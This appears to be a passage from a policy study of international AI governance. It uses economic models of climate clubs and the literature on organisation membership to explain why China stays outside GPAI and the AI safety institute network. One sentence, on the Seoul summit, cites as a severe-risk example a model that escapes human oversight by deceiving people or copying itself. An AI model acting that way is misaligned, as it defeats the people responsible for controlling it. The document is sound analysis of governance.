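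Two countries can improve on this by agreeing to count the damage they do to each other. Larger agreements tend to collapse because each new member raises the price that all members should charge, which increases the gain from leaving. Ten identical countries would form five pairs and reach a fifth of the best price. If the countries differed only in size, the largest would pair with the second largest. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be an example of such a pair. If AI is similar in this respect, a deal between the two leading powers could be easier to sustain than a broad club that one of them founds and the other joins later.

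Nordhaus proposed a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested all 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. No region joined when the tariff was zero.

He calculates whether the United States would gain by joining when all other high-income countries belong to the club and the carbon price is $25 a ton. Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion a year on cutting emissions as a member and avoid $10.7 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $1.2 billion. As an outsider, it would spend only $0.3 billion and still avoid $7.3 billion in damage, mostly because of the members' cuts. Its net gain would be $7 billion, which leaves it $8.2 billion better off than as a member.

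A 4 per cent tariff reverses the result. The members' tariffs would cost the United States $15.6 billion a year if it stayed out. If it joined, it would gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. Overall, it would be $35.5 billion better off as a member and $8.6 billion worse off as a non-member.

For carbon prices of $25 a ton or less, tariffs of about 2 or 3 per cent were enough to bring in all or nearly all the regions. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in everybody, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the harm a tariff does to an outsider stays the same. With medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower when the club demanded $100 than when it demanded $50, because so many countries refused the higher price that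 the few members' tariffs hardly hurt those outside. An AI bloc might likewise need little pressure to get a rival to accept modest principles, but be unable to make it accept limits subject to inspection.

In Nordhaus's model, Canada joined in 88 per cent of the 40 combinations with a tariff, the European Union in 83 per cent, the United States in 70 per cent, and China and Russia in 63 per cent each. The model treats China and Russia as economies with given levels of trade and carbon and leaves out military rivalry, so these figures are not predictions of what either country would actually do.

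Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing international trade law to forbid it, but China has already answered American chip controls with restrictions on critical minerals. A small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, so members of his club have a reason to keep applying it, whereas banning chip exports costs a country's own companies sales. He makes the same contrast with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which are likely to raise energy prices in Europe.

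### Growing from a few founders

Nordhaus designed his club in advance and then calculated who would join. The political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues instead simulated clubs that grew from a few enthusiastic founders, in studies including *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump* (Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues, 2017). One simulation had 141 participants, with the European Union counted as one. Members spent 1 per cent of their national income on cutting emissions and gave each other better access to their markets. Other countries joined when they expected to gain more than they paid. Each new member enlarged the shared market, which could persuade another country to join, and sometimes nearly every country did.

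The founders could also promise to cut their own emissions further if a particular outsider joined. These promises did little by themselves but worked much better when the club also offered trade benefits. The benefits were set at a level that would be worth about 0.6 per cent of national income to each member of a club made up of the European Union and the United States. With both the promises and the trade benefits, every group of founders tested ended up with a club covering around 80 per cent of world emissions. A bloc could make a similar offer on AI by promising stricter limits on its own companies if its rival accepted some too.

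Climate clubs needed founders with large economies. A club of thirty of the countries most vulnerable to climate change could attract only China with trade benefits alone, even on the most generous assumptions. The clubs also admitted any country that met the spending requirement, and they did well only if members had no serious conflicts over other matters. A bloc founded against a rival excludes that country from the start and already has a serious conflict with it.

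The founders might pay a reluctant country to join. Nordhaus excluded such payments because he thought quarrels over the money would break up the club. If three members split a gain of 300 equally, for example, two of them can propose taking 110 each and leaving 80 for the third. Whatever the division, some pair would do better under another. But in *Side payments*, another simulation, one or two large emitters could start a club that grew to cover much of the world's emissions, provided the benefits of cutting them were about three times the costs. The payments would come to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Western governments made similar offers to Russia in the 1990s, including access to the satellite launch market, but by then they no longer regarded it as an enemy.

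### More members, weaker rules?

In the example with seven states, every state must follow the same rules. Gilligan (2004) questions the supposed trade-off between breadth (the number of members) and depth by dropping that requirement. If each state can make a different commitment within one agreement, a reluctant newcomer need not weaken the others' commitments. The seven could commit to 10, 9, 8, 3, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 34, compared with 21 under a common standard of 3.

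Gilligan also points out that important organisations admitted members fairly freely at first. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) included India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world, from 1948, and former colonies of members joined easily. The founders of the International Monetary Fund did not seem concerned with limiting membership to countries that supported stable, fixed exchange rates. The Fund had 39 members when it opened in 1946.

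Unequal commitments make sense when one state's effort is useful whatever the others do. If China tests its models for a tendency to help people make pathogens, other countries are safer even if their own tests are stricter. But neither power would want to accept a much tighter limit on military uses of AI than its rival. The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes unequal duties, but the difference is between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. Gilligan's solution is therefore more promising for safety practices than for limits on military power.

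A large membership may cause problems later even if it causes none at the founding. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* separates the early effect from the later one and looks for the later one in the GATT and the WTO. These bodies suit the study because they usually decide by consensus and because the depth of trade rules is easier to measure than that of most international rules. But the trade rules tightened in 1995, after the membership had spread, so growth does not always prevent an organisation from deepening its rules.

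### What enlargement looks like from outside

Existing members seldom know whether an applicant means to keep its promises. Kydd (2001) argues in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* that entry requirements can help them find out, because a state committed to cooperation will accept conditions that a less committed one will not. He studied NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. NATO expected candidates to have democratic governments, keep their armed forces under civilian control, and settle disputes with their neighbours.

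The requirements have to be difficult enough to put off insincere applicants without putting off everyone. Suppose membership is worth 5, and the burden of the reforms is 3 for a sincere applicant and 7 for an insincere one. Only the sincere applicant will make them. If the burdens are 1 and 2 instead, both will apply and the members won't learn which one is sincere. But a rival may want to join for other reasons. If access to the members' secrets makes membership worth 8 to an insincere rival, it will make the reforms despite the burden of 7 and look trustworthy.

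Kydd's main concern is how enlargement affects the states left outside. NATO faced a dilemma because admitting new members built trust and eased cooperation within the alliance but made Russia less trusting and harder to cooperate with, since Russia could not be sure that a larger alliance on its borders would remain peaceful.

This is a problem for the strategy of starting small and waiting. Downs and colleagues give founders a reason to admit each state as its preferences become stricter, but Kydd's argument suggests that each admission may make the remaining outsider less cooperative. In the example, a rival that might have moved from 3 to 7 could drop to 1 because it feels surrounded. Each new member of Pax Silica, the chip-supply group, could have this effect on China.

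### Whom organisations have admitted

Davis's book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) draws on *The forces of attraction* (2020), a statistical study she carried out with Tyler Pratt. The study covers 231 economic organisations and 164 states between 1949 and 2014. For each year, Davis and Pratt recorded whether each state belonged to each organisation it could plausibly have joined. They left out organisations that accept any state, and regional ones outside the state's own region. The state was a member in about 37 per cent of the 570,695 observations.

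The study measured political closeness mainly by the share of an organisation's members with which a state had a formal alliance. It also compared voting at the United Nations, and took account of trade, income, system of government and several other influences. When the share of allies rose from 15 to 42 per cent, the probability of membership rose from 35 to 41 per cent. An alliance with the organisation's largest economy added 12 percentage points. This fits China's two applications in 2004, whose different results seemed to depend largely on American support.

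Davis and Pratt then used a *mixture model* to estimate how much weight states gave to politics and how much to trade. This kind of model treats each observation as a blend of two explanations and estimates the proportions that best fit the data. Politics accounted for 44 per cent of the weight and trade for 56 per cent. When they considered only ties to the largest economy, the political share rose to 56 per cent.

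Alliances and membership could be correlated because something else causes both. To test this, Davis and Pratt looked at 68 states that had gained or lost at least ten alliances in a single year. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to join organisations with their new allies and less likely to join organisations with their former allies. This makes it more likely that alliances affect membership but doesn't prove it, because a revolution or the collapse of a superpower also changes much else. The finding also matches Russia's experience in the 1990s, when the country entered Western clubs after changing sides.

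Alliances mattered more when states founded an organisation than when they enlarged one, so a rival's chances of joining may improve somewhat after the founding. But alliances mattered more than twice as much in security organisations as in economic ones. They mattered least in environmental organisations. Davis and Pratt think this is because bodies that restrict harmful activities have fewer benefits to give allies.

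The IAEA attracted members by offering reactors and training, and an AI body could offer chips or computing power. But the more valuable the benefits, the more reason members have to reserve them for friendly countries. A body that only restricted dangerous activities might be less selective, but it would also give outsiders less reason to join.

The statistics are better evidence that allies have an advantage in joining than that enemies stay out, because most states without an alliance are not hostile to each other. Countries that had fought deadly clashes with an organisation's members were, if anything, slightly more likely to belong to it, perhaps because neighbours are more likely both to fight and to join the same organisations. An average over hundreds of organisations also cannot give the chance that a particular bloc will admit a particular rival.

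Members that regret admitting a state usually remain in the organisation with it. States left an organisation in only 0.12 per cent of the observations in which they could have, and alliances had no clear effect on whether they left. Davis warns that members who later become hostile to each other can obstruct reform. She also doubts that an organisation can demand much change from an applicant that mainly wants the status of membership, as Russia arguably did in the G8.

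### When the applicant is a military rival

In most of these models, a state considers only whether it would be better off inside or outside the club. A military rival also cares how much the other side gains, since a richer or more capable opponent may be more dangerous. Davis and Pratt give this as one reason states steer economic benefits towards allies.

The joining condition can include this worry. In the first example, the state gained 2 by joining (7 minus 5). Suppose its entry also brings the existing members 6, and it counts each unit they gain as half a unit lost to itself. Its gain of 2 becomes a loss of 1, so it stays out, even though joining would have benefited everyone. The members may reason in the same way and refuse to admit it.

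Some safety measures largely avoid the difficulty because neither side fears the other getting better at them. Examples include making banks safer and the American help in preventing unauthorised Soviet nuclear launches. AI measures that make accidents less likely without making a model more capable could have the same advantage.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Members of Nordhaus's climate club can see whether a country has adopted the required carbon price, and a year of cheating does little damage. A government that secretly trains a forbidden AI system might gain an important lead before anyone noticed, so its rival may not consider a later penalty enough. Nordhaus also left out disasters that begin suddenly once emissions pass a threshold. He thought a group that kept the world below such a threshold might survive one country leaving, but not several countries entering and leaving.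 AI agreements meant to prevent a catastrophe could be similarly unstable.

### Founding a competitor

An outsider can also improve its position by creating an alternative institution, which Morse and Keohane call *competitive regime creation*. They also describe *regime shifting*, in which an outsider takes an issue to an existing body whose rules or membership suit it better. This is easier than founding a new organisation, but the body's other members may not share the outsider's aims.

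Either move raises V in the joining condition. When the alternative was worth 4, the outsider compared 7 with 8 and stayed out. The older organisation could still persuade it to join by raising the benefits of membership from 5 to 6, or by reducing the cost of compliance from 4 to 3. A competing organisation can therefore lead to a compromise, as the signalling argument about contested multilateralism suggests. But the older organisation's members might prefer to keep their rules and do without the outsider, especially if they founded the organisation to counter it.

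The competitor also gives other countries a choice. If they can join only one organisation, both organisations have an incentive to attract them with lighter obligations, which may weaken both sets of safety rules. Countries that can join both may carry information and standards between them. China's AI organisation could have either effect.

A competing organisation can be as selective as the one it was created to counter. Davis expects that if China leads the next enlargement of international organisations, it will favour its friends and write rules that serve its own goals. The United States might then be applying for entry or waiting outside.

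## 2018–2024: the OECD AI principles and the Global Partnership on AI

In May 2019 the OECD adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. China and Russia do not belong to the OECD, but they endorsed a copy of the principles at a G20 meeting less than three weeks later. In June 2020, 14 countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which requires its members to accept the same principles. It has since grown to 46 countries, but China and Russia are not members.

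### Drafting the principles

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on the digital economy decided to ask a group of experts what principles might help people trust AI. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their conclusions into a draft and approved it in March. Ministers from the member countries adopted it on 22 May as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

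The first part contains five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in developing, deploying or operating AI. They should use it to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality or protecting nature. They should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", and build in safeguards such as allowing a human to decide. They should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge the result. They should keep each system secure and safe throughout its life, and keep track of data and decisions so that others can investigate what it did. The fifth principle makes AI actors accountable for following the other four.

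The second part advises governments to fund research, build the digital infrastructure that AI needs, regulate flexibly, prepare workers for new jobs and cooperate with each other.

An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but a government that adheres to one makes a political commitment, and other governments expect it to do its best to follow it. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles (Global Government Forum, *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*, 2020). Five years later, the principles had 47 adherents, including the European Union (OECD, 2024).

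### What China endorsed

The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, with every member present. They attached "G20 AI Principles" to their joint statement, and G20 leaders welcomed the principles at the Osaka summit later that month. The five principles in the G20 (2019) text match the OECD's word for word, apart from spelling. China and Russia therefore endorsed the phrase about human rights and democratic values.

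The G20 ministers weakened the commitment attached to the principles. The OECD had recommended that governments "promote and implement" the five principles and act on the advice in the second part of its recommendation. It had also told its committee to write practical guidance and report on how governments were carrying out the recommendation. The ministers called the whole G20 annex non-binding. They said that the G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note" of the advice to governments, the diplomatic term for acknowledging a text without approving it. They did not ask anyone to report on what members did next.

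The advice is hardly controversial, so the weaker wording may reflect a reluctance to take instructions from the OECD, to which several G20 members do not belong. The ministers went further in 2020, when they supported both parts and each promised to advance the principles. But Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies* records that they would do so "in accordance with national priorities", which let each government decide what the promise required.

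China therefore committed itself to a general approach but not to any particular action. It did not become an adherent of the OECD recommendation, and no other government gained a right to examine its conduct. The wording about democratic values was also easier for China to accept than it looks, because the principles' examples of these values include freedom, privacy, equality and labour rights, but not elections or a free press, and the Chinese government describes its own system as democratic.

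This is close to rule adoption without membership, though China did have some say. G20 ministers issue a joint statement only when every member agrees, so China could have objected to any phrase. But China had no vote when the OECD wrote the principles or when it revised them in May 2024. The revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm, and that efforts against disinformation should respect freedom of expression. Neither point is in the text that China endorsed in 2019.

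### A panel like the one on climate

While the OECD's experts were at work, Canada and France were planning an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced the idea in June 2018 and published a mandate in December. According to WIRED, they modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Under the mandate, the panel would produce reports on subjects such as privacy and the future of work. The mandate refers to human rights and cultural diversity, but not to democracy or China.

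The sponsors of the AI panel looked for participants mainly among friendly countries, whereas the climate panel includes nearly every country in the world. Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018) reported that a French minister expected the AI panel to include the G7 and EU countries. By May 2019 Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain, India, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest.

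That month the two governments also published a draft declaration of ten values, described in the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Participants would have to promote and protect "democratic values, processes and institutions". This wording is more demanding than the OECD's, since a one-party state can more easily profess democratic values than claim to protect democratic institutions. If China had been interested in joining, it would have had good reason to think the sponsors did not have it in mind as a member.

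### The American objection and Kratsios's argument

The sponsors hoped to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in 2019, but the United States was the only G7 member that refused to join. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer at the White House, told WIRED in January 2020 that the group might be "too heavy-handed" and hold back useful technology. She also thought it would duplicate the work of the OECD, whose principles the United States had already endorsed.

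Cédric O, the French minister for digital affairs, had tried to persuade the Americans in Washington a month earlier. He told WIRED that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want a "Chinese model", in which a government uses AI to control its population. France was using China as an argument for the partnership before the United States did.

The White House changed its mind about the Global Partnership on AI in May 2020. Its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020) that authoritarian governments were twisting AI to violate people's rights. His example was China's response to the coronavirus, in which the authorities reportedly used colour codes to decide who could go out and who had to quarantine. He argued that nations had to choose which vision of AI would prevail, and that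 democracies should use the partnership to defend theirs.

Kratsios also complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations, according to *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Excelsior. The South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China* reports that he acknowledged the Trump administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but thought this one important as a check on China's approach.

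His argument had a gap. If the danger was that China would write the standards, the obvious remedy was a body that could write better ones, but Kratsios told the Associated Press that American negotiators had "worked very hard" to make clear that the partnership would not set standards or make policy. It could still help democracies agree on what to say in the bodies that do set standards, which may be all he wanted.

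Kay Mathiesen, who studies computer ethics at Northeastern University, suggested a different reason for the United States to take part. American technology companies operate worldwide and might have to follow any regulations the other G7 countries developed, even if the United States didn't join. Joining gave Washington a chance to keep the partnership from producing such regulations. On this view, the United States had the same reason to join as any outsider that other countries' rules might affect, and China was the easier reason to give to an administration that disliked international bodies. Kratsios's statements are consistent with both motives, and he may well have had both.

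To bring in a reluctant ally, the sponsors agreed in negotiations to give the partnership less authority than they had first proposed. Under the organisational plan in the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), countries would have committed to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the partnership concentrates on practical projects and does not develop "high-level AI norms or policy". It does not work on national defence, and its members take on no legally binding obligations.

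### A statement that does not mention China

The G7 technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership on 28 May 2020, and the founders formally established it on 15 June. They were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

In the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, the members promised to support AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD recommendation, and said they looked forward to working with other interested countries. The statement does not mention that the American government had justified joining as a way to counter China.

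GPAI is therefore a bloc in a limited sense. The United States said openly that it wanted to counter China, and a French minister had made a similar case. But Canada and France had begun with a plan for assessing research, and there is little sign that Mexico or Slovenia joined to oppose anybody. The Quint, an Indian news site, called China's absence "conspicuous" at the time, in an article on India's role in the founding.

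### Who could join, and who decided

Any country could apply to join GPAI. Its government sent a letter explaining why it wanted to join and confirmed that it accepted the OECD's principles, either by adhering to the OECD recommendation or by endorsing a copy of the principles in GPAI's own rules. The five principles in that copy have the same wording as those China had endorsed at the G20.

Under the 2022 rules, a council of officials from every member country then assessed the applicant's commitment to the principles and how active it had been in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad. The council also considered the expertise available in the applicant's region. The rules set no score or threshold, so the conditions were as vague as those Davis found in most organisations. The ministers made the final decision. If anyone objected, they voted, and the applicant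 needed a two-thirds majority, so with 29 members voting, ten could keep a country out.

Members could also expel a country, which Wassenaar's members cannot do. A simple majority on either of two governing committees could start a review of whether a member was acting consistently with the principles, and two-thirds of the ministers could then end its membership. The country could reply during the review and apply again later, but a government with a poor human rights record might reasonably fear that joining would expose it to a public examination.

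### Growth, India's year in the chair and the merger

Published membership lists show how the partnership grew. The totals include the European Union.

| Date | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | The founders | 15 |
| December 2020 | Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain | 19 |
| November 2021 | Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel, Sweden | 25 |
| November 2022 | Argentina, Senegal, Serbia, Türkiye | 29 |
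| July 2024 | 16 OECD countries, through the merger | 45 |
| By February 2026 | Malta, Saudi Arabia | 47 |

All but one of the ten countries that joined in 2020 and 2021 already belonged to the OECD, the exception being Brazil. The partnership expanded further beyond the OECD in 2022, when Argentina, Senegal and Serbia joined, but none of the newcomers was a state the founders had wanted to counter.

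India became the lead chair for 2024. It was a founding member of GPAI but did not belong to the OECD, which hosted the partnership's secretariat. At a meeting in New Delhi in 2023, the members had promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity" and to recruit more low- and middle-income countries. That same year they failed to negotiate a new hosting agreement with the OECD, so the partnership needed another arrangement by mid-2024.

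A working group that began with 18 members developed two options (GPAI 2024). The partnership could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could combine with the OECD's own work on AI under the GPAI name. In March 2024 the members chose to combine, partly to reduce costs and the duplication that Parker had predicted four years earlier.

Countries outside the OECD had reason to worry about becoming second-class members, so the agreement puts all participants on an "equal footing" in every discussion and decision. Their citizens were also to become eligible for jobs in the secretariat. One member, unnamed in the plan, asked for this equality to be clarified further, along with who would oversee the budget. The partnership would still follow the OECD's rules of procedure. Ministers approved the merger in New Delhi on 3 July 2024. According to the Press Information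 Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), they also called on countries to join whether or not they belonged to either organisation.

The merger also made it harder for a rival to join. Members now admit newcomers by consensus instead of a two-thirds vote. Applicants must adhere to the OECD recommendation itself; endorsing a copy of its principles is no longer enough. Outside countries may attend as observers, but only if the members agree by consensus. The United States could therefore block China from observing as well as from joining.

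### GPAI in 2026

The partnership's ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. GPAI (2026) reports that the ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia and noted growing interest from other countries. Members pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, which still lists the United States as a member.

Through GPAI, more than 500 experts track national AI policies, study AI agents and collect tools for testing whether systems are trustworthy. The partnership also supports a scheme through which companies report how they follow a voluntary code of conduct that came out of the G7. None of this requires a government to limit what its companies build or to let anyone inspect them. GPAI has grown from 15 members to 47 but has moved little on the scale from principles to inspected limits.

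Some members see no conflict between the partnership and its possible competitor. Brazil and Serbia signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, as The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports.

### Why China is not a member

There appears to be no public record in English that China applied to join GPAI, or that any member invited it or asked informally whether it was interested. A private approach might have left no public record, but as far as outsiders can tell, the members never had to decide whether to admit China.

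One explanation is that the values test kept China out. The founders described themselves as democracies, and the admission rules allowed them to refuse a country over its treatment of human rights. Kratsios had named the Chinese government as the example of what the partnership opposed. Chinese officials could expect an application to fail, as their application to the Missile Technology Control Regime had in 2004.

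China had endorsed the same five principles in 2019, so the written test cannot have been the obstacle to its joining. Its admission depended on whether the members would believe that endorsement. Kratsios complained about Chinese surveillance less than a year after China had endorsed principles on privacy and human rights, so he evidently gave the endorsement little weight.

Saudi Arabia's admission makes it harder to argue that GPAI's values exclude every undemocratic state. The country is an absolute monarchy, but it had to satisfy the members that it was active in advancing AI grounded in human rights, and none of them blocked it. The members may have relaxed their standards by 2026, when they were eager to expand. But Saudi Arabia is also a long-standing partner of the United States, and its different treatment fits Davis and Pratt's finding that organisations favour their members' allies.

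The other explanation is that GPAI had too little power to give China a reason to join. It could not set standards, and its members did not penalise outsiders, so both the benefit of membership and the penalty for staying out were close to zero in the joining condition. China could read GPAI's published reports without joining, and Chinese companies were already pursuing the standards they wanted at the United Nations, where China has a seat. Joining would also have meant asking a group that included the United States to judge China's human rights record.

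But dozens of other governments joined GPAI despite its weakness, presumably because membership demanded little of them and brought some prestige and contacts. China has also taken part in arrangements that were no stronger, endorsing the G20's AI principles and attending the Bletchley summit in 2023. Neither required it to apply for admission or let other governments assess its values. GPAI's weakness therefore explains China's absence only in combination with the need to apply.

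China did not try to join, probably because the benefits were small. If it had tried, the politics of admission would probably have made joining difficult. Since the merger, members would have even more reason to hesitate to admit it, because China would gain a veto like the one Russia has in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

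## 2023–2026: the AI summits and the network of safety institutes

Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, whereas China would have had to apply to join GPAI. China has endorsed the main declaration at three of the four summits in the series. But the first two summits also produced a network of AI safety institutes, and China is not among its ten members.

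### The quarrel over the invitation

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, defended the invitation to China in a speech a week before the summit, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" unless governments at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. His predecessor, Liz Truss, called on him to withdraw the invitation. As Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, she argued that the Chinese state used technology to oppress people and that nobody could reasonably expect it to keep an agreement made at such a meeting.

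Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the Conservative Party, thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, another Conservative who wanted a tougher policy towards Beijing, called China's invitation broadly good news. He saw a risk that China would learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he preferred taking that risk to shutting China out before the conversation had started.

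The government compromised with its critics by dividing the summit. Chinese officials could attend the first day, while the second would include sessions for "like-minded" countries. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said on television that it might not be appropriate for China to join those sessions.

### One declaration with China, one agreement without it

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, but took on no specific duties. They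 also resolved to back an "internationally inclusive" network of researchers studying how to make frontier AI safe.

At the summit, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that every country should have an AI safety institute and that the institutes should work together, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. He was responding to the news, which he had heard that morning, that Britain and the United States were each founding one.

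The next day Sunak chaired a smaller session with the leaders or senior representatives of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) and the European Union, along with ten AI companies, none of them Chinese. Their agreement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), covered tests of advanced models, before and after release, for abilities that might threaten national security or public safety. Governments would work on these tests with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities" and share the results where they could do so securely.

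China did not agree to the testing plan on the second day, and it remains unclear whether it turned the plan down or never had the chance to accept it. Its science ministry said afterwards that the vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting that day, although the British had not listed him as a participant or put him in the group photograph. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), the ministry would not explain why China had not agreed to the plan, and the British would not discuss individual countries' participation.

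Some participants at Bletchley wanted to go much further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that developers should sometimes have to prove a model safe before releasing it, and that governments should test models during training. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

### Seoul: China in the room but not on the list

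The leaders at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 met mostly to continue the work of Bletchley's second day, and they represented the same ten countries and the European Union. Their declaration, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), calls for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values". The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights but not democracy. China joined only the Bletchley Declaration, but the phrase "democratic values" need not by itself have kept it out of the Seoul one, because China had endorsed a reference to democratic values at the G20 in 2019.

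Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a longer statement the next day. They planned to define the point at which a model's risk becomes severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help a terrorist group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The United States and Britain signed. China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

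Like China, Brazil and Ireland agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Seoul list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China's absence matters more because the ministers were beginning to discuss limits on the kind of models that mainly American and Chinese companies build.

One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, under which developers promised to publish the level of risk at which they would take extra precautions. Two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in early 2025. A Chinese industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology drew up its own version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats this as evidence that safety ideas can spread to China without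 a formal international body. This is close to rule adoption without membership, though the companies adopted the rules voluntarily and no foreign institute can check whether they follow them.

### Paris and New Delhi: from safety to benefits

France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. China signed the final statement, which called for inclusive, open, ethical and safe AI. According to RTHK (2025), Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the meeting that China was willing to work with other countries on security and to share its achievements.

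This time the United States and Britain refused to sign. Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks earlier and within hours had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. His vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation and said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to DW (2025). A British government spokesperson made nearly the opposite complaint, that the declaration contained too little about global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

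India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. ThePrint (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, China and Russia endorsed its declaration, together with more than eighty other countries and organisations. Security and trust are one of the declaration's seven themes, which also include wider access to AI resources, economic growth and the use of AI in science. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits around the world. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

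| Text | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | Not listed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Seoul leaders' declaration and statement of intent, May 2024 | Not listed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Seoul ministers' statement | Attended, did not join | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
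| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China endorsed the broad declarations but none of the texts on testing or severe risk. The pattern for the United States is less clear. It rejected the non-binding Paris statement, then a year later, under the same president, endorsed the New Delhi text, which was also non-binding. China endorsed the New Delhi text too, but by then governments had largely stopped using the summits to negotiate about dangerous models, and the more technical work had moved to the institutes.

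### The institutes form a network

The British and American AI safety institutes started work soon after Bletchley. The British institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It tested, for example, whether a model made it easier for a novice to attack a computer network. Japan, Singapore and the European Union set up similar bodies in early 2024.

At Seoul the eleven leaders attached the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) to their declaration as a short annex. They cite the testing session at Bletchley as their starting point and announce a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The institutes might exchange tests and data, monitor accidents, and tell each other about models' capabilities and weaknesses. The leaders also mention "research security", which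 means keeping sensitive research away from people who might misuse it.

The network thus grew out of the part of the Bletchley summit that the British had reserved for like-minded countries. The larger group of countries at the summit had promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network, but it did not found this one.

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at Seoul, and in September 2024 she and the secretary of state announced its first members. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent but took part only through the European Union, and Kenya joined without signing it.

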